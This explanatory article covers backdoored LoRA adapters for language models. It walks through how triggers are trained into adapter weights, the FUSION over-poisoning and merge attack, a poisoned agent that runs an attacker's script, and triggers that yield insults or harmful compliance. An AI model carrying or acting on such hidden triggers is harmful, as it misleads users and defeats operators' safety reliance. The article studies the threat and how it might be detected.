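# Poisoned LoRA adapters: hidden triggers that make language models produce toxic or harmful text

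## How a small adapter can carry a hidden trigger

A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes how a language model behaves. Hobbyists and companies train adapters to give a general-purpose model a speciality, a house style or the voice of a fictional character, and many publish them for anyone to download. A poisoned adapter looks like any other. The model answers normally until a chosen word or phrase appears in the prompt, then produces text the adapter's maker picked in advance, such as an insult, dangerous medical advice or a link to a phishing page. Researchers also call these Trojan or backdoored adapters. In *The Philosopher's Stone*, Dong, Xue and colleagues (2023) describe themselves as the first to investigate the threat for language models. They worked with LLaMA and ChatGLM2, two model families from 2023 that newer ones have since overtaken,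 so the early figures should be cited with their date.

### From fine-tuning to LoRA

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Fine-tuning takes a finished model and continues its training on pairs of a prompt x and a response y, adjusting the weights to lower the loss

L(x, y) = − Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the response. The loss falls as the model gives those tokens a higher probability. Nothing in the formula separates a helpful response from a harmful one, so whoever picks the pairs picks the behaviour.

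Most of the weights sit in large matrices. Each matrix W takes in a vector v, the model's running representation of the text at that point, and returns the vector Wv. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every entry of every W, which for a big model means storing a second model of the same size. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing W and training only a correction to it. In the notation of Dong and colleagues, the correction is

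ΔW = (α/r) AᵀB

If W has m rows and n columns, then B has r rows and n columns, and A has r rows and m columns. The number r is the rank, usually small, and α is a fixed scaling constant. For an input v, the layer now returns Wv + (α/r)Aᵀ(Bv). B first reduces the input to r numbers, then Aᵀ turns those numbers into a shift of the output. (Hu and colleagues swap the roles of the two letters and write the product as BA.) They start the output-side matrix at zero, so an untrained adapter changes nothing, and its effect comes only from training on the examples.

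A rank-r adapter for an m by n matrix has r(m + n) parameters. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4096 as an example of a layer's width and 8 as an example of the rank. With those values, the adapter for a 4096 by 4096 matrix has 8 × 8192 = 65,536 trainable parameters, about 0.4% of the matrix's 16,777,216. A full adapter modifies many matrices but is still small. *Code2LoRA* (2026) puts a conventional adapter of 18.5 million parameters at about 37 megabytes. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

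A user can also add ΔW to W once and keep only the sum. The merged model runs as fast as the original, and it has no separate adapter file to inspect.

### A rank-one trigger, worked by hand

Consider a toy layer with three inputs and two outputs. The first output is the score for an ordinary next word, the second is the score for the attacker's word, and the model prints whichever word scores higher. The frozen matrix W copies the first two inputs to the outputs and ignores the third. In this example, earlier layers set the third input, called the trigger direction, near 1 when the trigger is in the prompt and near 0 otherwise.

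Now we add a rank-one adapter with α/r = 1, B = (0, 0, 1) and A = (0, 4). The product AᵀB is zero except for a 4 in the bottom right corner.

| Input v | Bv | Scores without adapter | Scores with adapter | Word printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0) | 0 | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | ordinary |
| (3, 1, 1) | 1 | (3, 1) | (3, 5) | attacker's |
| (3, 1, 0.1) | 0.1 | (3, 1) | (3, 1.4) | ordinary |
| (3, 1, 0.6) | 0.6 | (3, 1) | (3, 3.4) | attacker's |

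If the input has no component along the trigger direction, Bv is zero and the adapter leaves the output unchanged. When the full trigger is present, the attacker's word becomes more likely than the ordinary one. This selectivity carries over to larger layers, because a rank-8 adapter on a 4096-wide layer responds to at most 8 independent input directions and has no effect along at least 4088 others.

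The last two rows of the table are closer to real life. Real input vectors are almost never exactly perpendicular to the trigger direction, because phrases share words, grammar and meaning. If the trigger is a polite request for more detail, every innocent request for more detail will overlap with it. A small overlap does no visible harm, since the ordinary word still scores highest. A larger overlap changes the output even though the trigger is absent, which is called a false trigger. The threshold in the toy layer is an overlap of 0.5, but rescaling the adapter moves it. At half strength, even the full trigger only produces a tie.

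Training has to set that tipping point so that prompts with the trigger cross it and other prompts don't. Examples with the trigger make the attacker's word more likely, while clean examples keep it unlikely elsewhere. In tests by Dong and colleagues, every adapter produced the attacker's keyword in fewer than 1% of answers to prompts without the trigger. The worst LLaMA adapter did so on five of the 518 test prompts (0.97%).

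A real model is more complicated than the toy example. It has dozens of layers with non-linear steps in between, the trigger usually spans several tokens, and attention has to carry information about the trigger to the position where the model writes its answer. Training also finds the direction in B, which nobody sets by hand. But a small adapter can still work in the same basic way, and its low rank is not much of an obstacle. When Hu and colleagues adapted two of GPT-3's attention matrices to turn questions into database queries, accuracy was 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64.

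Dong and colleagues list fitting a trigger into so few parameters, on top of a useful skill, among the attacker's difficulties. Later measurements suggest that storage is not the bottleneck. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained adapters on sequences of random tokens, which can only be memorized, and measured how many bits the adapters retained. LoRA adapters held 2 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter on a very small base model, and rank-one adapters on two Qwen2.5 models held 2 to 2.5. Each sequence was 64 tokens long and carried 704 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the 65,536 parameters of the single layer above would have room for about 186 such sequences, while a trigger and a target sentence need the space of one or two.

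That conversion is rough, because memorising noise over a very long time differs from learning when to produce particular text. A second experiment by Tan and colleagues is closer to poisoning. They planted two-digit secrets in the training records of an ordinary task and compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains on the written answers, with a reinforcement-learning method that only rewards answers the model has sampled. The supervised adapter stored 92% of the bits of the secrets. The reinforcement-learning adapter stored none, because the model sampled the secrets too rarely to be rewarded for them. Text planted in a supervised training set tends to stay in the adapter, even when it is unrelated to the task.

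### What the attacker is after

The trigger is the word or phrase that sets off the hidden behaviour. The target output is the text the attacker wants when the trigger appears. A poisoned example is a training pair whose prompt contains the trigger and whose response contains the target output.

Write T(x) for the prompt x with the trigger worked in, and g(y) for the response the attacker would like to see in place of the normal response y. Let M₁ be the model with the poisoned adapter and M₀ the same model with a clean one. Up to notation, Dong and colleagues ask for two things:

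1. M₁(T(x)) = g(y) for every test pair (x, y).
2. M₁(x) ≈ M₀(x) for every prompt x without the trigger.

A backdoor is effective if the model produces the target output whenever the prompt contains the trigger, and stealthy if the model never produces that output without the trigger. Experiments measure these two properties as rates. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts that yield the target output, and the false trigger rate is the share of untriggered prompts that yield it.

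The function T either inserts a phrase into the user's request or ignores the user's text and returns one fixed request, so that the whole prompt is the trigger. Dong and colleagues call the first kind a "backdoor" and the second "poisoning", which is narrower than the usual meaning of poisoning. In the insertion experiments, the poisoned examples replace clean ones, while in the fixed-request experiments they are added to the clean set. An injection ratio of 0.3 therefore describes a different training set in each type of experiment.

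The second condition makes a poisoned adapter hard for users to detect. A few dozen prompts or a standard benchmark will test only whether the adapter behaves well without the trigger, and a competent attacker has trained it to do so. Dong and colleagues also count popularity as part of the attacker's goal. The adapter should be at least as good as unpoisoned alternatives, because it can do harm only if people download it.

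### Three positions from which to attack

How hard it is to implant a trigger depends on what the attacker controls. An attacker who can only contribute training data is in the weakest position. They add poisoned examples to a public dataset and wait for someone else to unknowingly train an adapter on it. They cannot choose the adapter's rank or the length of training, or check whether the trigger works. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows that poisoned data can reliably implant a backdoor in a LoRA adapter, and measures how small the poisoned share can be and how much the result varies between training runs. Both measurements matter most to this kind of attacker, who gets only one attempt and does not run the training.

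An attacker who trains the adapter, as in *The Philosopher's Stone*, has a much easier task. They choose the data, the proportion of poisoned examples and when to stop training, and they can test the adapter and start again if the results are poor. In their conference slides, Dong and colleagues say the attack takes only about three hours on a consumer graphics card, and in the paper they spent less than $20 per dataset on having a commercial model rewrite the poisoned examples into more natural prose. The attacker can't see what users type or control how their software samples answers, so the trigger has to be something people are likely to write unprompted, such as the standard opening of a translation request, or something the attacker can get them to write through the adapter's description page.

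The third attacker merges existing adapters, which means adding their weights together without further training. In *LoRATK*, by Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), this attacker needs the base model, a useful adapter that somebody else has published, and a dataset for the hidden behaviour. The attacker does not need the useful adapter's training data, which is often private. The attacker trains one adapter that contains only the backdoor and can then try adding it to one popular adapter after another.

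The last two positions can overlap. The attacker in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) also starts from a published adapter without its training data, but works out what the adapter does from public information, builds a backdoored version and republishes it. Interpreting any result requires knowing who ran the training, because a success rate from an attacker who tuned every step is weak evidence of what a handful of bad rows in a public dataset would do.

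### Why anyone loads a stranger's adapter

*LoRATK* argues that people have a reason to download adapters from strangers, because companies publish base models but not the thousands of small specialisations that people want on top of them. This answers an old objection to research on backdoored language models, that nobody would download an unknown person's model when large companies offer well-tested ones for free. One of the paper's main examples is role-play, where users often collect adapters for particular characters in semi-private communities and run them on their own machines, with no provider to step in if the output becomes harmful.

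Trying out an adapter also takes almost no effort. The file is small, and serving programs such as vLLM and ExLlamaV2 support hot-swapping, which lets the user exchange one adapter for another while the base model stays in memory. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) notes that enabling LoRA in the most common software library takes two extra commands.

On 8 May 2025, Liu and colleagues counted the shared adapters for four popular models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for model files, and checked how many were LoRA adapters.

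| Base model | Shared adapters | Of these, LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-hf | 1,909 | 1,836 (96.2%) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 936 | 896 (95.7%) |
| Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 850 | 783 (92.1%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 848 | 796 (93.9%) |

The numbers have grown since. In *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) report hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters on the site, and more than 1,000 fine-tuned variants of Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct alone. They were left with 958 after discarding adapters with no licence, unusual features or broken weights. They did not recount how many adapters were LoRA and how many were other kinds, so the shares in the table are still from May 2025.

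The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that users can download an adapter and use it immediately without any institution having reviewed it, and that backdoors are hard to find by inspecting the weights directly. According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, users often do only a quick sanity check.

Many shared adapters are not much use, which qualifies the picture of a thriving market. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) drew 80 public adapters at random, 40 for each of two families of base model, and found that only 6 passed an audit for the intended base model. The most common fault was that the adapter belonged to a different version of the model, which is harmless. The 2026 recycling study also tested its 958 adapters on 62 tasks. Some improved on the base model by more than 5%, but few did meaningfully better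 than a new adapter trained on 100 examples of the task. A user who has 100 good examples may therefore have little need for a stranger's adapter, but users without examples may still need one. They presumably include most people who just want a character to talk to.

Download counts are a poor measure of how often people run adapters. The closest usage data come from image generation. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) analyses 24 days of records from Alibaba's commercial image generator. Of 68,195 processing records, 22.3% loaded at least one adapter and 1.6% loaded several. Adapters were part of everyday use in that service, though language models may well differ.

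### Reported cases, and what they contained

Dong and colleagues disclosed their findings to Hugging Face. On its advice, they checked the projects reported on a security vulnerability platform and found no reports of Trojan adapters. Attackers have used Hugging Face since then, but the cases documented in 2026 involve a different kind of attack.

In May 2026, a repository posing as an official OpenAI release reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it came with a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows machines. The page showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, but investigators suspect the attackers inflated that figure, so popularity is not a reliable sign of safety. In July, security researchers published flaws in Hugging Face's library for image models.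 Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* explains how a crafted repository could run code on the user's computer while the model was loading; the company had released a fix in May. Both cases involve malicious code that acts on the computer, whereas poisoned weights are only numbers that load normally even in the safest file format and cause harm through the text the model writes.

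One case from November 2026 is easy to mistake for a poisoned adapter. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. In some of them, a trigger phrase in the user's message set off hidden behaviour. The trigger was in the chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. When the phrase appeared, the template added an instruction that the user never saw, and the model followed it. Two other models carried a Windows program in the unused space after the weights. In each case, one can rebuild a clean file without changing the weights. This would not fix a poisoned adapter, because its trigger is in the weights themselves.

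None of these reports describes an adapter with a trigger trained into its weights, and as of late 2026 the evidence for poisoned adapters comes from laboratories. It is unclear how reassuring this is, because a scan can miss a poisoned adapter. Düzgün, who also wrote the scanning tool, designed it to find suspicious templates and stray bytes without running the model, and a scan like that would pass a poisoned adapter as clean.

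## Over-poisoning an adapter and adding it to a clean one: the FUSION attack

Dong and colleagues designed the FUSION attack to poison a popular adapter without its training data. The attacker trains a second adapter on unrelated data until it produces the target output even on ordinary prompts. Users would soon discard this adapter on its own, so the attacker adds its weights to those of the unmodified popular adapter. In the researchers' tests, a model with the combined adapter answered ordinary prompts normally and still responded to the trigger.

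The paper compares FUSION with two attacks that train a single adapter in the usual way. The baseline attack pastes a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed target sentence into ordinary training pairs. The other, POLISHED, uses a commercial model to rewrite those pairs so that the trigger and target read naturally. In the "regeneration" variant of POLISHED, the commercial model blends the target sentence into the existing response, while in the "new output" variant it writes a new response around the target.

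### A loss that counts only the target

The attacker starts with any public set of prompts and responses and works the trigger into some of the prompts. Dong and colleagues used 9,846 general-purpose pairs in many languages. Call the target sentence s, with tokens s₁ to sₖ. For each pair (x, y), training minimises

L(x, y) = − Σᵢ log p(sᵢ | x, s₁ … sᵢ₋₁) if x contains the trigger

L(x, y) = − Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) otherwise

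The second line is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The first line drops everything in the response except the target sentence. Suppose a poisoned response has 190 tokens of useful answer and 10 tokens of target (invented figures). Under the ordinary loss, 190 of the 200 terms train the model to answer the question as usual, even when the trigger is present. FUSION keeps only the 10 target terms, so nothing in a triggered example trains the adapter to give a normal answer. The formula also places the target directly after the prompt, before any useful text.

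The formula Dong and colleagues published differs from this one by an extra minus sign in front of each sum. Cross-entropy is already −log p, so minimising their version would make the target less likely and spoil the ordinary answers too. The extra sign is almost certainly a slip, because their text describes an adapter that learns to predict the target.

They call the resulting adapter over-poisoned. It produces the target output with high probability on triggered prompts, but also produces it on clean prompts. They don't report how often it does so on clean prompts before merging. They mention only in passing that an injection ratio of 1.0 can push false triggers above 90%, without saying for which attack. To limit the over-poisoning, they shortened training as the share of poisoned examples rose, choosing the lengths by hand.

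### Adding the two adapters

The second step involves no training. Write the clean adapter's correction to a matrix W as A₁ᵀB₁ and the over-poisoned adapter's as A₂ᵀB₂, with the scaling constants folded in. The merged model uses

W + A₁ᵀB₁ + A₂ᵀB₂

so each input passes through both corrections, and neither changes the other within that layer. The attacker adds the products, which is different from adding the small matrices and then multiplying. (A₁ + A₂)ᵀ(B₁ + B₂) would contain two cross terms, A₁ᵀB₂ and A₂ᵀB₁, that nobody trained. The sum of a rank-64 adapter and a rank-8 adapter has a rank of at most 72, so it's still a small file.

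Dong and colleagues also count the difference between a fully fine-tuned model's weights and its base model's weights as an adapter. They therefore treat Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, as LLaMA plus a very large clean adapter. Merging with that adapter just means loading the over-poisoned adapter on Vicuna instead of on LLaMA.

In one example, a user asks the merged Vicuna how to build a PC and includes the trigger. The model writes an introductory sentence, then the target sentence with the attacker's link, then a sensible list of steps. It also extends the link with a page name that was not in the target sentence but fits the question. The baseline model puts its link at the end of the answer, unchanged.

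### Why the merged adapter might behave on clean prompts

Dong and colleagues explain the effect through attention, the part of a transformer layer that sets how much each earlier token contributes at the position where the model is writing. The layer scores every earlier token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, so if one token's weight rises, the total weight on the others must fall.

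According to the FUSION paper, over-poisoning builds a very strong link between the trigger's tokens and the target's tokens. Links between other tokens stay close to zero because the short training hardly changes them. However, a weak link also forms between ordinary prompt words and the target, which makes the target appear on clean prompts. The clean adapter adds its own links among ordinary tokens. After merging, these compete with the weak link in the softmax and suppress the unwanted effect.

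Dong and colleagues write that the softmax flattens the link between trigger and target, but this wording needs some correction because a clean prompt has no trigger in it. On a clean prompt, the link that has to fade is the weak one between ordinary words and the target. When the trigger is present, its stronger link to the target has to survive the same competition. The explanation therefore works only if the trigger's link to the target is much stronger than that of ordinary words.

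The balance is easier to see in the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, which softmax also turns into probabilities. If the target's first token has score a, the best normal token has score b, and we ignore all other tokens, the probability of the target's first token is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). The scores below are invented.

| Adapter | Trigger in prompt | Target's score | Normal token's score | Probability of target |
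|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-poisoned, before merging | no | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| Merged | no | 2 | 5 | 5% |
| Merged | yes | 9 | 5 | 98% |

In this example, the clean adapter adds 4 to the normal token's score whether or not the trigger is present, and the trigger adds 7 to the target's. The 4 is enough to outweigh the spillover on clean prompts but not the trigger's effect. If the clean adapter added 8, the two tokens would tie at 9 on the triggered prompt and the attack would work half the time. If over-poisoning had raised the target's score on clean prompts to 6, the merged adapter's false-trigger rate would return to 73%. In a real model, the contributions don't simply add up, because there are non-linear steps between the layers, but an attacker faces the same kind of trade-off.

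There is little direct evidence for this explanation. Dong and colleagues illustrate the attention account with a sketch, but they measured no attention weights before or after merging. Their adapters also modify all the linear layers, including those in the feed-forward modules, which process each token separately, so their experiments can't show which part carries the trigger. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* tests a different attack, which stores the backdoor only in feed-forward modules and merges it with a useful adapter that changes only attention. The backdoor survived, and accuracy on the useful task moved by around one percentage point or less. This doesn't refute the attention account of FUSION, but it does mean that a trigger can survive a merge even when the backdoor is stored entirely outside attention, so attention looks like one of several possible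 explanations.

### Carrying the trigger to other versions of LLaMA

The best evidence that FUSION works is behavioural. Dong and colleagues took adapters from all three attacks, each with an injection ratio of 0.3, and combined them with four fine-tuned versions of LLaMA at 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters. The four versions were Vicuna, the public chat adapter Guanaco, and two ready-made adapters from Hugging Face trained on the Alpaca and LongForm instruction datasets.

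The table shows the keyword matching rate, the percentage of triggered prompts whose answer contains the attacker's keyword (here, the address of a made-up phishing site). The baseline has two columns, one with the trigger and target at the start of the text and one with both at the end. POLISHED is the regeneration variant.

| LLaMA version | Baseline, start | Baseline, end | POLISHED | FUSION |
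|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guanaco 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 38.0 | 97.7 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.0 | 1.0 | 64.9 | 79.9 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 71.0 | 99.8 |
| LongForm 7B | 2.1 | 0.2 | 65.4 | 98.7 |
| Guanaco 13B | 0.0 | 23.8 | 48.7 | 89.6 |
| Vicuna 13B | 1.0 | 19.9 | 57.9 | 96.0 |
| Alpaca 13B | 2.7 | 29.5 | 76.3 | 99.6 |
| LongForm 13B | 68.9 | 32.6 | 60.0 | 99.4 |
| Guanaco 33B | 0.0 | 26.5 | 69.5 | 99.6 |
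| Vicuna 33B | 0.4 | 38.0 | 84.0 | 99.8 |
| Alpaca 33B | 21.4 | 91.7 | 94.4 | 100.0 |
| LongForm 33B | 91.7 | 81.3 | 90.2 | 100.0 |

FUSION ranges from 80% to 100% and POLISHED from 38% to 94%. More than half of the baseline's 24 figures are below 3%, including all eight on the smallest model. The baseline does best on the two 33B models in the last rows, but still trails FUSION there by 8.3 points. The new-output variant of POLISHED, which is not in the table, reached only 3% to 48%.

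On the model it was trained for, the baseline comes close to 100% at this ratio, so combining it with a clean adapter destroyed most of its effect. Dong and colleagues read this as support for the idea that merging detoxifies, but the result only partly supports it. The drop shows that a clean adapter can suppress a trigger, whereas FUSION relies on the clean adapter suppressing the spillover while the trigger still works. To test that, one would want the over-poisoned adapter's false trigger rate before and after merging.

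The comparison is also slightly uneven, because Dong and colleagues made the over-poisoned adapter to be merged and the other two kinds to work on their own. For the baseline and POLISHED, the table shows what happens when a user loads a poisoned adapter on a version of the model that the attacker didn't train for, which matters in practice but has little to do with FUSION. On the small models, the baseline adapter would mostly do nothing. The table doesn't give the spread across training runs, and all four versions are general instruction-followers, so it provides little evidence about merging with a narrow specialist.

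A later test did use specialist adapters, and FUSION did much worse. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* compares its own attack with an adapted version of FUSION on four public adapters. The comparison also includes a heavily poisoned adapter that the researchers trained from scratch and did not merge.

| Public adapter | FUSION: success | FUSION: false triggers | Unmerged: success | Unmerged: false triggers |
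|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier | 55% | 20% | 95% | 24% |
| Chatbot | 64% | 39% | 85% | 74% |
| Remover of personal data | 31% | 3% | 76% | 47% |
| Medical questions | 21% | 9% | 72% | 57% |

This is the closest available substitute for the missing before-and-after test. The merged adapters had fewer false triggers than the unmerged ones, far fewer in two cases, but their attack success rate also fell. In terms of the invented scores, the clean adapter seems to have outweighed the trigger as well as the spillover. The merged adapter also scored below the clean one on three of the four tasks, and *LoRATK* likewise reports that FUSION can make the clean adapter worse at its task.

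It isn't a clean replication. The description of the adapted attack mentions training on a poisoned dataset followed by simple addition, but not the target-only loss, which is supposed to make the trigger strong enough to survive. The merged and unmerged poisoned adapters may have come from different training runs. In two of the four cases (the chatbot and the medical adapter), the trigger was a topic rather than a phrase, which is harder to define precisely. So the 80% to 100% in the first table holds for chat-style versions of LLaMA from 2023, with the original recipe and a third or nearly a third of the examples poisoned. Under other conditions, the figure could be a lot lower. For newer models, Dong and colleagues report only that the baseline still works on LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3.

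### An agent that runs the wrong script

Dong and colleagues use "agent" to mean a language model connected to software that carries out what it writes. The target output of a poisoned agent can therefore be a command, whereas a poisoned chatbot can only write text. They tested this with the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA and LangChain, a common framework for connecting models to tools. Smaller versions of LLaMA often failed to use the tools.

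The trigger was an ordinary request to install a well-known program. The agent was supposed to respond by downloading and running a script from an address the attacker chose. The experiment used a harmless public script that prints a greeting. This is a fixed-request attack, so a ratio of 1.0 means as many poisoned examples as clean ones.

Real users wouldn't repeat the request word for word, so Dong and colleagues had a commercial model reword it in 100 ways and added 100 unrelated commands as a control. They counted how often the answer contained the download command, then checked by hand how often the output would execute.

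| Attack | Injection ratio | Contains the command | Executes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.1 | 77% | 52% |
| Baseline | 0.3 | 70% | 64% |
| Baseline | 0.5 | 34% | 30% |
| FUSION (on Vicuna) | 0.3 | 50% | 28% |
| FUSION (on Vicuna) | 0.5 | 55% | 23% |
| FUSION (on Vicuna) | 1.0 | 99% | 86% |

The table doesn't show that over-poisoning is the stronger method for this task. FUSION scored 86%, against 64% for the best baseline, but it did so at a ratio of 1.0, where the paper has no baseline result. At the two ratios where both attacks were tested, the baseline did better: 64% to 28% at 0.3, and 30% to 23% at 0.5. Dong and colleagues still have some reason to call the two comparable, because the baseline declined between 0.3 and 0.5 and might well have done badly at 1.0, and FUSION needed much less training.

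The last two columns differ because a model can produce the attacker's command inside an answer that doesn't follow the agent framework's exact format, and the software won't run such an answer. At a ratio of 0.5, the framework rejected more than half of the FUSION outputs that contained the attacker's command, so a keyword count alone would have overstated the danger. Neither attack triggered the download on any of the 100 unrelated commands, at any ratio.

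FUSION was not effective in a second test at any of the ratios tried. The user asked the agent to send an ordinary email, and the agent was supposed to send a message with a phishing link instead (the site did not exist). The baseline produced the link in 45% of cases at a ratio of 0.1 and 63% at 0.3, but stopped working at 0.5. Dong and colleagues suggest that the email tool's instructions, which the framework places around every request, are longer than the other tool's and may distract attention from the association between trigger and target, or make training unstable. They did not test either explanation. If the first is right, it is evidence against the idea that an over-poisoned association overrides the text around it, because longer ordinary text was enough to defeat it here.

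Language models have become far better at using tools since LLaMA, and many more people now let them run commands. Whether this makes a poisoned adapter more dangerous depends partly on where the agent runs. Dong and colleagues recommend using a sandbox, an isolated environment where a bad script can do little damage, or a filter that checks the model's output before anything executes.

### Would anyone notice?

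Dong and colleagues ran stealth tests on both FUSION and POLISHED. The simplest counted false triggers, where an adapter produces the attacker's keyword on a clean test prompt. The prompts were ordinary questions from the same collection as the training data, so this was an easier test than using wordings close to the trigger. FUSION's worst adapter produced the keyword on two of the 518 prompts (0.39%). Across both attacks, the LLaMA adapter with the most false triggers was a POLISHED one on the 33B model.

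They also checked whether poisoning made the answers worse. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, with the largest drops on the 13B models. FUSION had one visible side effect at low injection ratios, where the over-poisoned adapter trains for longer. At a ratio of 0.01, 46.5% of the largest model's answers to ordinary prompts mixed at least two languages, compared with 20% for the base model. An English-speaking user would surely notice this but might not understand why it was happening.

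GPT-4 judged the models' quality more broadly. For each of 80 questions, it compared a tested model's answer with GPT-3.5's and recorded a win, a tie or a loss for the tested model. All the models below have 33 billion parameters.

| Tested model | Injection ratio | Win | Tie | Lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA with clean adapter | none | 19 | 16 | 45 |
| POLISHED, regeneration | 0.3 | 12 | 24 | 44 |
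| POLISHED, new output | 0.3 | 19 | 23 | 38 |
| Guanaco, clean | none | 30 | 15 | 35 |
| FUSION on Guanaco | 0.05 | 29 | 21 | 30 |
| Vicuna, clean | none | 44 | 17 | 19 |
| FUSION on Vicuna | 0.3 | 42 | 14 | 24 |

Dong and colleagues stress that the poisoned models mostly lost less often than the clean ones, and conclude that the poisoned models' quality held up or improved. But fewer losses don't show an improvement if wins also fall. The regeneration variant of POLISHED lost one fewer comparison than the clean adapter but won seven fewer. The differences in the table are mostly small, and a user who saw only one model's answers would have trouble noticing them.

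FUSION's other results in this test are less reliable. Dong and colleagues report eight settings for it, and in four of them the wins, ties and losses add up to 61, 61, 70 and 71 instead of 80. Those four settings also have the fewest losses, between one and four each. Even if every missing question were a loss, they would still have fewer losses than the clean models, so that part of the claim holds. But in the two incomplete Vicuna settings, the wins drop from 44 to 13 and 17, and they would reach only 22 and 27 if every missing question were a win. GPT-4 apparently rated the poisoned Vicuna as tied with GPT-3.5 on many questions where it had preferred Vicuna before, so someone who chose Vicuna for its quality would get a somewhat worse model.

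Finally, Dong and colleagues asked 30 master's and doctoral students in computer science who already knew about language models and poisoning attacks to compare answers from clean and poisoned models. They used adapters with an injection ratio of 0.3 because they expected heavy poisoning to damage quality the most. Each student filled in one questionnaire about POLISHED and one about FUSION. Each questionnaire had ten questions without the trigger, and each question came with one answer from the clean model and one from the poisoned model, in random order. The students said which answer was better and which model they thought was poisoned. A correct identification scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0.5 and a wrong identification scored 0, so guessing gives an average of 0.5.

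The students averaged 0.407 on POLISHED and 0.426 on FUSION, so they were wrong more often than right. On quality they slightly preferred the poisoned models, with scores of 0.586 and 0.583, where 0.5 means no preference. The two results may be connected, since a student who expects a poisoned model to write worse will pick the clean one as poisoned whenever the poisoned model's answer looks better. The students said they judged by features such as length and formatting. A score below 0.5 could still reflect a detectable difference, since reversing every answer would have given 0.593 on POLISHED. But with only ten questions per model, the shortfall could easily come from which questions were drawn.

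The students could judge whether poisoning had affected the model's everyday writing, such as by introducing odd phrases or making it less fluent, and it seems it hadn't. The test was demanding because they knew one of the two models was poisoned and could compare them side by side, which ordinary users can't do.

Ten untriggered questions can reveal the trigger only by luck. For a model with a false trigger rate of p, the chance of at least one false trigger in ten prompts is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. That is 3.8% at FUSION's worst rate of 0.39%, and 9.3% at POLISHED's worst rate of 0.97%. The students would almost certainly have done better with triggered answers. Dong and colleagues showed them some at first, but stopped because the made-up phishing address gave the poisoned model away. When they removed the address, the students found the triggered answers as fluent as the clean ones. A real attacker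 would use a more convincing address, so it is still unknown how many people would catch a triggered answer in practice.

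## Insults, unsafe answers and slanted text: what triggers have been shown to produce

Dong and colleagues used a fake link, a fictitious drug and a harmless placeholder script as target outputs, and they write in their ethics statement that they did not attack models to generate unethical content. A phishing link in an answer about building a PC is harmful, but few people would call it toxic. The direct evidence that a trigger can produce toxic text therefore comes from other researchers, who use "toxic" to mean several different things.

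### Three meanings of toxic output

The plainest meaning of "toxic or harmful text" is abusive language that insults or threatens the reader. Harmful compliance means answering a request the model would normally refuse, such as one for help with a crime. Negative slant means disparaging a named person, company or group in an answer that otherwise looks ordinary.

Insults, unsafe answers and slanted text harm different people. Insults harm users who type the trigger by accident. People who get unsafe answers usually know the trigger and want the answer, so the trigger works like a password. This kind of adapter does damage mainly where an operator offers a model to the public and relies on it to refuse harmful requests. Slanted text affects readers' opinions, and is most effective if they never notice the slant. The best trigger therefore depends on the attacker's aim. A nonsense word can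 unlock unsafe answers, but insults and slanted text need triggers that innocent people type.

Researchers have built models that produce insults, unsafe answers and slanted text in response to triggers. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, made backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B to test detection methods. One gives a fixed hateful reply, one complies with harmful requests and one takes a negative view of a particular person. They trained the harmful-compliance model twice, once with LoRA and once by full fine-tuning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes two older public models. The first, built on Llama-2-7B, repeats a declaration of hatred when the prompt opens with a fixed marker. The second no longer follows its safety training when two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* surround the request.

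### The BackdoorLLM benchmark

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of more than 200 experiments, reports success rates for data-poisoning attacks that fine-tune chat models with LoRA. The four target outputs are an insult, a refusal, harmful compliance and a wrong label in a classification task. The last is included only for comparison with older work.

Li and colleagues call the insult target "sentiment steering" and define it as pushing the model's text about a topic in a positive or negative direction. But when Liu and colleagues reused the training data, they found that the poisoned answer is always the same short insult, whatever the prompt. This part of the benchmark therefore tests abusive language and provides little evidence about slant. The refusal target is also a single fixed sentence, an apology for not following the instruction. It makes the adapter useless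 when the trigger appears, but it isn't toxic.

The benchmark has five types of trigger:

- BadNets, named after an early attack on image classifiers, puts one made-up word at a random place in the prompt.
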